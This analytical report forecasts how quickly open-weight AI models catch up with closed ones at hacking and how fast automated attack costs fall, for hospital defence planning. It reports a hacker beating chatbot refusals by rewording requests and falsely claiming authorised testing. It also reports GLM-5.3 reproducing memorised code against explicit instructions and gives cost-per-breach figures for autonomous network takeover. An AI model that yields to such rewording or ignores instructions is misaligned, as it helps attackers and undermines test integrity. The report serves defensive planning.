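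The next strong open model arrived a month later, so a hospital that read only the exploit result might have overestimated how much time it had. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding real vulnerabilities, although it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Z.ai also said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

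Outside testers then confirmed much of GLM-5.3's ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found the model could build complete exploits without human help. They had described Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits of this kind. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3's results as close to Mythos Preview's but not equal to them.

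Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so its judgement needs outside support. Epoch AI's browser experiment provides some. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. The victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. By this evidence, open models came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits about four months after its announcement. The results also show that Kimi K3's zero in July was a poor guide to what open models could do in August. But the tests differ from ExploitBench, so they can't show how GLM-5.3 would have done on the 41 tasks that Kimi K3 failed.

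Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. It has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used much more computing power (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A developer can therefore greatly improve an open model within about three months without training a new one from scratch. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model even passed GPT-6 Astra on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

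Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking looked more modest in AISI's December test. Kimi and Mythos 5 had the same tools and no internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards were off, according to Faisal. On Doing Life, Kimi completed three of ten attacks and Mythos 5 completed two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither model took over Zero Energy, which both Astra models had done, so a gap remained that the general index did not show.

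AISI found no clear difference between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on these ranges, but with only ten attempts each, either model could be well ahead of the other. Mythos 5 came out in June and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, which gives a lag of about five months. AISI notes that Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier of June and is not Anthropic's most capable model.

The threat from open models can grow even if their lag behind the leading models stays the same. In the summer the best open model got stuck a third of the way through an unprotected network, and by November an open model could sometimes take over a network with basic protection. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the leading closed models of December 2026 during 2027.

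### Why the estimates disagree

Some models have already seen the answers to the tests they are given. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, and this contributed to its answer. The recalled code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported what it had already found. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the weights. The model repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

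Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, so contamination makes the lag look shorter only if open models gain more from it. CAISI's programming results suggest they might. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 78.0% and 41.7%. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated programming test.

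A simpler explanation for part of that contrast may be that easy tests leave little room for a difference. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake.

Token limits can affect a comparison more than the lag does. Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, and the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's own rate. A comparison that gave one model a small budget and the other a large one could therefore eliminate the measured lag or double it. AISI avoided this by giving all models the same limits, and its pairings of open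 and closed models stayed the same when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task. An attacker has no such limit and can spend more on a weaker model.

Weak elicitation usually makes open models look worse than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. People who download a model can spend months finding better prompts and tools, so open models may reach a given capability somewhat earlier than the tests indicate.

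Open models tend to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, a better harness might fix it quickly. Irregular's tests of whole attacks also suggest a fairly long lag, of up to eight months. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and Irregular compared its progress to that of closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

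Finally, companies have models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it, so the lag would be longer if measured from its first use inside the company. The hospital, however, should measure the lag from the announcement to the day the weights are available.

### The range to plan with

| Estimate | Published | What it compares | Lag in months |
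|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Average for January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by strict score |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public and private tests of many skills | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| CAISI, all skills | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 4 |
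| Lyptus Research, cyber | 2026 | Time horizon of GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| AISI, cyber, earlier models | July 2026 | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks and ranges | 4–7 |
| Barry, cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, cyber ranges | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 | About 5 |

For hacking, a planner should assume a lag of four to seven months, counted from the first public report of a capability in a closed model to the day anyone can download a model that has it. The ten estimates in the table share some models and tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They describe the best open model, which is the relevant one for defence because an attacker needs only one capable model.

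Deadlines should follow the short end of the lag estimates, because finishing a defence three months late is much worse than finishing it three months early. Four months is not a safe minimum, because Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview was announced. The long end of the estimates can help planners decide how long to keep temporary measures running if nothing has happened yet.

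In the hospital's case, a lag of four to seven months from 7 April 2026 would end between early August and early November. GLM-5.3, which was strong at writing exploits, appeared in August. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could take over small networks, followed in November. The range fits these releases well, though partly because it draws on measurements from the same year.

For general office work, programming or research, a lag of four to ten months is more realistic, since the private benchmarks suggest longer lags. None of these figures applies to biology. AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other capabilities, and a model's lag in one skill has already proved a poor predictor of its lag in another.

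## How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, the price of using it largely determines how many targets attackers can afford. If taking over a hospital's network costs $5,000 in computing, an extortion gang has to choose its victims carefully. If it costs $5, the gang can try every hospital and dental practice in the country. So besides the lag of four to seven months, the hospital group needs to estimate how quickly the price of an attempt will fall and when the capability will run on a computer that an attacker can own.

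The cost per target also depends on whether an attacker can reuse the attack. A browser exploit that costs roughly $1,000 to build, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, works on everyone who hasn't updated their browser. An attacker who wants to take over company networks has to pay for a new attack on each one, so falling prices make a bigger difference for network attacks.

### Three ways a capability gets cheaper

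A developer may sell a smaller closed model that does what its large one used to do. According to data collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 74% on a set of mathematics problems at a price of $15 per million tokens. Eight months later, in July 2024, GPT-4o mini scored 79% at $0.26. The developer can keep every safeguard when this happens, because requests still go through its servers, but it has to extend those safeguards to its cheap models in time. Anthropic, for instance, passes flagged Fable 5 requests to an older model, which is safe only while the older model lacks the dangerous ability.

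Attackers can also run a large open model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, on rented data-centre machines. Trained refusals and any weaknesses the developer left on purpose, such as the cut in Kimi's hacking ability that AsiaOne reported, remain until someone removes them. A company that hosts the model can filter requests and ban customers. An attacker can avoid those controls by renting bare servers and loading the weights, but the rental company will still have payment records that investigators can request.

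A small open model may run on a laptop or gaming computer, where the only safeguards are those trained into its weights. After buying the machine, an attacker pays only for electricity. However, one machine can make only a few attempts at a time, and a small model may not be good enough to succeed.

### Prices at a fixed level of performance

Customers usually pay for a hosted model by the token. Epoch AI measured how fast that price falls for the same quality of work. It took scores that leading models had reached on six tests, found the cheapest model at each later date that did at least as well, and fitted an exponential trend to the prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and answered about 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 answered 53% correctly for $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of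 matching GPT-4 on these questions fell 40-fold each year.

For other combinations of test and score, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They fell most slowly for general-knowledge questions at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fastest for the science questions at the level of GPT-4o. The 900-fold figure comes from just four models released over seven months. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest falls would last.

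The price per token can also mislead, because reasoning models use many more tokens to work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI left them out for that reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) included them in *The Price of Progress* by measuring the cost of running a whole test. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025 among the models that offered the best performance for the money. Among all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

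The rate again depended on the level of performance. For the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The study's programming test is probably its closest match to hacking, but that test covered only 19 models, and the result was consistent with no fall in price.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from competition between sellers. They looked only at open models, which many companies host and therefore sell at thin margins, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining fall in price, about 3-fold a year, probably reflects better algorithms. An attacker who keeps the same machine gets the saving from better algorithms but not from newer chips.

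*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower price falls. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. But Du groups models by market tier, and the models in a tier improve over time, so the price of a fixed capability should fall faster than the price of a typical economy model.

The 5- to 10-fold estimate is the most useful of these for planning because it covers the cost of a complete job and includes reasoning models. Prices may fall more slowly if computing power becomes scarce. According to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

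Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole test on the newest models stayed flat or rose over time, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. A planner should expect a new capability to be expensive when it first appears, then to become cheap as other models catch up.

### How long until it runs on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. It can hold a model of up to roughly 40 billion parameters, compressed to about half a byte per parameter, with some memory left for the text the model is working on. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 75 times too large to fit on the card.

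The small models trailed the frontier by 6.3 months on a composite index, by just over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and by 12.4 months in head-to-head comparisons judged by users. Epoch AI summarised this as a lag of 6 to 12 months, but cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

The lag is probably even longer for hacking. Epoch AI assumed that the model had to keep only 8,000 tokens in memory, but an agent that attacks a network for hours must keep track of far more. By Epoch AI's figures, 20,000 tokens would take up about 15 gigabytes instead of 7. That would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters, although some techniques can save part of this memory.

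Epoch AI had not updated the measurement by November 2026, and the newer evidence is weaker. The investor Tunguz wrote that a free Google model running entirely on a phone matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o came out, but the comparison relied on a test of short programming exercises. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier at hacking, this implies a total delay of at least 22 months. Osman's business is local AI, so the forecast may be optimistic.

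One to two years from the frontier announcement seems a reasonable planning range for hacking. For the abilities Anthropic announced in April 2026, that is April 2027 to April 2028. The hospital shouldn't wait until then to act, because attackers can rent hardware in the meantime.

### What hacking costs now

In July 2026, AISI compared the cost of open models with the cost of the older closed models they had matched on AISI's short hacking tasks and ranges.

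| Models | Cost per task that both always solved | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | About $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | About $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 cost about two fifths as much per task as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. Much of the saving comes from switching to a cheaper supplier, which an attacker can do only once, so it would be a mistake to read these gaps as yearly trends. Extrapolating the 45-fold fall, which took five months, would give a fall of about 9,000-fold in a year.

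The costs per task are based only on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On harder tasks the cheaper model may fail more often, and the attacker has to pay for the failed attempts too. If each model's cost per attempt stayed the same, GLM-5.2 would lose its cost advantage over Opus 4.6 if it succeeded less than 40% as often. DeepSeek V4-Pro would keep its advantage over Opus 4.5 until it succeeded less than about 2% as often. But a low price doesn't help if the model gets stuck on every attempt, and on the range The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the more expensive closed models.

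AISI used the model developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed. Developers can also sell below cost to win customers and raise prices later. An attacker who rents private servers pays for them even when they are idle.

The best cost figure for whole attacks is AISI's, at about $42 per success by Kimi K3.1 Pro. Faisal specifies that this is what the successful runs cost through a paid online service, with a limit of 200 million tokens per attempt. The figure excludes failed runs and the labour of choosing a target, setting up the harness and using the access afterwards.

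### From cost per attempt to number of targets

To include failures, suppose that a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. An attacker who keeps trying can then expect (1 − *p*)/*p* failures for each success, so:

cost per success = cost of a successful attempt + (1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of a failed attempt

Kimi K3.1 Pro took over Doing Life, a small company network, in three of ten attempts, so *p* is 0.3 and the attacker can expect 2.33 failures per success. If each failure costs $42, the same as a success, the failures add $98, for a total of $140. A failed attempt may cost more than a successful one, because a stuck model can keep using tokens until it reaches its limit. If failures cost $84 each, the total rises to $238. An attacker can save money by stopping hopeless attempts early.

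The success rate matters even more than the cost of failures. With only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so at $42 per attempt, each success could cost between $65 and $600.

If the success rate stays at 30% and every attempt costs the same, a budget of $10,000 covers the following number of networks now and a year from now:

| Fall in price over the year | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Networks taken over for $10,000 |
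|---|---|---|---|
| None (December 2026 prices) | $42.00 | $140 | 71 |
| 1.7-fold | $24.71 | $82 | 121 |
| 5-fold | $8.40 | $28 | 357 |
| 10-fold | $4.20 | $14 | 714 |
| 31-fold | $1.35 | $4.52 | 2,214 |

The middle rows, for 5- and 10-fold falls in cost, are the ones to plan with. Their estimates may still be too low, because next year's models will probably succeed more often as well as cost less. At a success rate of 60%, each budget would cover twice as many networks.

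Other factors make the numbers too high. All ten attempts were on the same simulated network, so they show how often a retry works, not what share of real networks would be breached. Nobody was defending the network, and Kimi started inside it, while a real attacker first has to get in. Suppose that buying a stolen login and paying someone to set up the attack cost $100 per network. The cost per success is then $240, and the budget covers about 42 networks. If the price of the model falls 10-fold, the cost per success falls to $114 and the budget covers about 88. In this example, making the model ten times cheaper only roughly doubles the number of victims, unless AI also takes over the rest of the work.

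On a harder version of Doing Life, Kimi had to break in from outside through a vulnerable website, the machines had up-to-date patches, and user accounts had fewer privileges. It succeeded once in ten attempts at $42 each, or $420 per success. That is three times the cost on the basic network, though with so few attempts the true difference could be much smaller or larger. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, an attack made three times as expensive will return to its original cost in about six to eight months. Defences that only make each attack more expensive therefore need regular strengthening. The hospital group also can't assume that its smallest clinics will be safe because attacking them costs more than it's worth.

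## What lengthens or shortens the delay

The hospital group based its estimate of four to seven months on past releases, so the estimate will hold only while the causes behind those releases stay the same. Training costs change gradually, but a company's access to rented chips or its willingness to publish weights can change in a day.

### Cheaper training

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute the spread of AI abilities to the falling cost of training. Each year a dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

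Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this fall. The access effect is that more organisations can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that an organisation can get a better model for the same budget. The biggest spenders therefore move on to new abilities while others reach the old ones.

Suppose an ability would cost $10 billion to train today, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. A leading company spends $1 billion on each model, a smaller rival spends $100 million, and a university group spends $1 million.

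| Year | Cost of training the ability | Who can afford it | What the leader's $1 billion buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | $1 billion of training |
| 2 | $1 billion | The leader | $10 billion |
| 4 | $100 million | The leader and the rival | $100 billion |
| 8 | $1 million | All three | $10 trillion |

The rival trails by two years because the leader's budget is ten times larger and the cost takes two years to fall tenfold. For other budgets and rates:

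lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

In practice the largest developers have also raised their spending. If the leader doubles its budget every two years, it gains the capability after about a year and a half, and the rival's lag grows to two and a half years.

The best models' lead over cheaper ones matters less when a task has a ceiling, a point beyond which a better model adds little. Taking over an unprotected clinic network is one such task. Once a cheap model can do it every time, an attacker gains little from a stronger one.

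The example also assumes that everyone trains their own models. If the rival publishes its weights in year 4, the university group gets the ability four years early. The hospital's delay therefore depends on how far the best developer willing to publish lags behind the frontier. That lag would fall to zero if a leading company published its own frontier model, and it would grow if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped publishing. After either event, past lags would no longer help predict future ones.

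Falling costs alone do not explain a lag as short as four to seven months. If they did, at the rate in the example, the follower would have to spend between half and two thirds as much as the leader. Yet *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the Chinese companies' ability to develop competitive models at substantially lower cost as a key advantage. They have probably saved money by learning from the leaders.

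### How followers learn from leaders

#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can send a closed model millions of questions through ordinary accounts and train on the answers, which is much cheaper than repeating the leader's research.

Most of the public evidence consists of accusations. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 and had switched between access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models (Constantin,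 *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

The timing raises a question about the July accusation, because the June shutdown meant the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. If Moonshot relied heavily on distillation, older models probably supplied most of the answers.

Better evidence came when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy. People familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that the new protections had slowed Moonshot's work and partly delayed Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5. This suggests that both companies had been using answers from the American models. But the sources were anonymous, and people at a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame something outside it.

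#### Whether filters protect against imitators

A model trained on another model's answers may also lack what those answers leave out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible explanation for why Kimi K3 failed to take full control with any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain little about exploits. If that is right, the filters on a closed model also limit what other models can learn from its answers.

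Any such protection was brief. Moonshot has an unpublished test in which a model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to run code of its own choosing. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months later, solved 81%. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the growing skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding. Neither the material nor the tasks require Claude's answers about hacking.

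Kimi K3's score also fits the hypothesis poorly. By Moonshot's count, the July model could build complete exploits for a third of the tasks, so it had learned at least some of the skill. Chrome's V8 may have been a harder target. Filtered answers may still have held Kimi K3 back, but a planner shouldn't expect them to hold back the next model for more than a few months.

#### Published methods, staff and stolen weights

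Open developers also learn from one another. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models and agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot says the design gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of computing power. If copying the design let a rival cut its training costs by a factor of 2.5, the rival would gain nine or ten months at the rate in the example. Other companies with enough chips can train the published weights further, as Moonshot did to make Kimi K3.1 Pro.

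Closed developers have become more secretive. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but in 2023 it released almost no such details about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues observed at the time that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. They gave no count of these moves, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Stealing a model's weights would eliminate the lag for the thief. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The accusations against Moonshot concern answers and chips, not stolen weights. A thief might keep the model secret, so the hospital would not find out about it by watching for new downloads. After a confirmed theft from a leading developer, a planner should assume that at least one capable attacker already has the model.

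#### Computing power

Followers still need chips. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. A week later, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was seeking more chips of that generation to train a significantly larger model.

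A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If Z.ai is right, a company's chip count will overstate how far a shortage sets the company back.

### Attempts to slow the spread

#### Restricted release

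Restricting a model to vetted users keeps it away from ordinary criminals and makes it harder to distil. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but open models came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits in about four months and matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks in about five. Open models lagged closed models on general sale by similar periods, so restriction had no visible effect on when open equivalents arrived. Nobody knows how quickly open models would have caught up if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. Anthropic's restriction could have only a limited effect on its own, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable hacking skills within weeks.

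#### Action against distillation

The protections at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have slowed the Chinese companies, but Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. Such protections delay a follower only until it finds another good model to distil, so planners should expect a lasting delay only if every developer near the frontier makes its models hard to copy.

#### The chip rule of November 2026

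Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced US chips. Moonshot is especially vulnerable because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. According to The Business Times, the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

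A longer interval between open releases raises the average lag but not the shortest one. If Moonshot were the only open developer, released a model every six months, and always matched the closed frontier of five months earlier, an ability that appeared just in time for the next model would become downloadable after five months, and one that just missed it after eleven. With a release every twelve months, the wait would be between five and seventeen months, and the average would rise from eight months to eleven.

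The hospital's deadlines depend on the shortest wait, so the rule is not a reason to postpone them. Other open developers also release models between Moonshot's releases, which reduces the rule's effect on the average wait. The shortest wait would grow only if the loss of computing power also made each new model weaker relative to the frontier.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. But the rule is only weeks old, and the companies have alternatives. Constantin reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and that Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. The rule also came too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public.

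#### Delayed weights

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for safety reasons. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for a delay. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

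The weights of GLM-5.3 are now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, without Z.ai's screening and monitoring. Epoch AI was ranking it as the top open-weight model for hacking by mid-October, which suggests that the weights came out at most two months after the August launch. A lag measured to the launch is too short by that delay, because an attacker who wanted to avoid Z.ai's monitoring had to wait for the weights.

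#### Removing hacking data

Before openly releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing security-related data from both stages of training that had contributed to its hacking skill. It kept the general programming tasks. Moonshot's launch post reports that, given three attempts at each task in the company's exploit test, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

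The comparison is unusual and useful, but the effect is small. If the skill grew steadily between Kimi K3 and the full version, the removal set Moonshot back by about two to four weeks of progress. However, all the scores Moonshot reported from this test would fit a set of just 21 tasks, of which the full version solved 19 and the released version 17. If the test is that small, chance could explain the difference. Moonshot has not published the tasks, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

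The removal also did little to limit what attackers could download. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, more than Kimi did with the data removed. Removing the data might work better if every open developer did it and removed more. But much of the skill seems to come with broad training in programming, so removing more data might also make the model worse at the work people want it for.

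### Whether the time is worth its cost

In her case for adaptation, Helen Toner accepts some delay, provided that defenders use the time. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber security, goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), where he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

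Uren's main example is a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. The hacker told the models the work was authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past every objection by rewording the request.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on a public model may not stop ordinary hacking. It is much weaker evidence against vetting, because nobody can get into a restricted programme just by rewording a prompt. Uren acknowledged in June that attackers could not yet ask an open model to run a fully automated campaign. By November, an open model could sometimes take over a small protected network by itself. The months in between were valuable to anyone improving their defences.

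In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI argues that companies should not openly release dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that broadly defeat the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can still repair those safeguards.

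Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, stresses that open models are valuable to defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems. Delangue argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this claim overstated.

How much an organisation gains from delay depends on how quickly it can change. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack. A hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment gains more from a few extra months, provided it has already ordered the replacements. Restriction can also hurt defenders by denying them the best tools for finding flaws in their own systems.

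The balance between attack and defence may differ between fields. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers can use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before others exploit them with weaker models. They doubt that this works everywhere, because even with a very good protein model, developers might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with the help of a weaker one. Where attack has such an advantage, they see a stronger case for restricting the capability itself.

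For cyber security, the evidence supports modest efforts to delay the spread of AI capabilities, but not plans that depend on the delay. The hospital should set its deadlines as if these efforts will fail and treat any extra months as a reserve.

### When a rival's release loosens safeguards

One developer's release can also change what others allow. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to capabilities, had a similar provision that year.

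The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic used the same argument to object to the US order against Fable 5.

Moonshot also ties its releases to its competitors'. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot applies that standard to future releases, its models should trail closed models by at least three months. But the standard allows more hacking ability as closed models improve, and Moonshot uses its own test to judge whether a model meets it.

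These provisions mean that a capability can become easier to access without technical progress. Under the hospital's statement about finding unknown flaws, only vetted users can get the model without safeguards. If a competitor publishes a comparable model, the hospital should check whether developers of closed models have relaxed their vetting or filters. If they have, an attacker who can't afford to host a 3-trillion-parameter model might get the same help from an ordinary subscription.

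## Estimating the arrival date and the date to start work

The hospital group can now use a lag of four to seven months to calculate when somebody has to start work. The arithmetic is simple, and the hard part is mostly choosing the right dates.

### The calculation

Two formulas are enough:

arrival date = date the frontier reached the capability level + lag

latest start date = arrival date + adoption delay − lead time

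The adoption delay is the time attackers take to begin using a capability once they can get it. The lead time is the time from deciding to build a defence until it works in practice. Claude Mythos 5 can serve as an example.

1. Find the date on which a closed model first met the capability statement. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026.
2. Add both ends of the lag. Four to seven months later is 9 October 2026 to 9 January 2027.
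3. Add the adoption delay. A planner with no evidence about the attackers should use zero. If the hospital had good reason to expect two months, the range would become 9 December to 9 March.
4. Subtract the lead time. Work on a three-month defence has to start between 9 September and 9 December 2026. Work on a twelve-month defence had to start between 9 December 2025 and 9 March 2026, which was three to six months before Mythos 5 came out.

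The best deadline within the range depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose the hospital loses *L* for each month it is late and *E* for each month it is early. The expected loss is lowest if the deadline is the date by which the chance that open models have already arrived equals *E*/(*E* + *L*). If being late is four times as bad as being early, that chance is 20%. If arrival is equally likely on every date between four and seven months after the frontier date, the deadline is then 4.6 months after the frontier date. If being late is nine times as bad, the deadline is 4.3 months after it.

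Nobody knows the true probabilities, so it is reasonable to use four months for most defences. But some temporary measures, such as shutting off remote access for doctors, do harm every month they last, so the hospital might plan those for the middle of the range.

### A check against Claude Mythos 5

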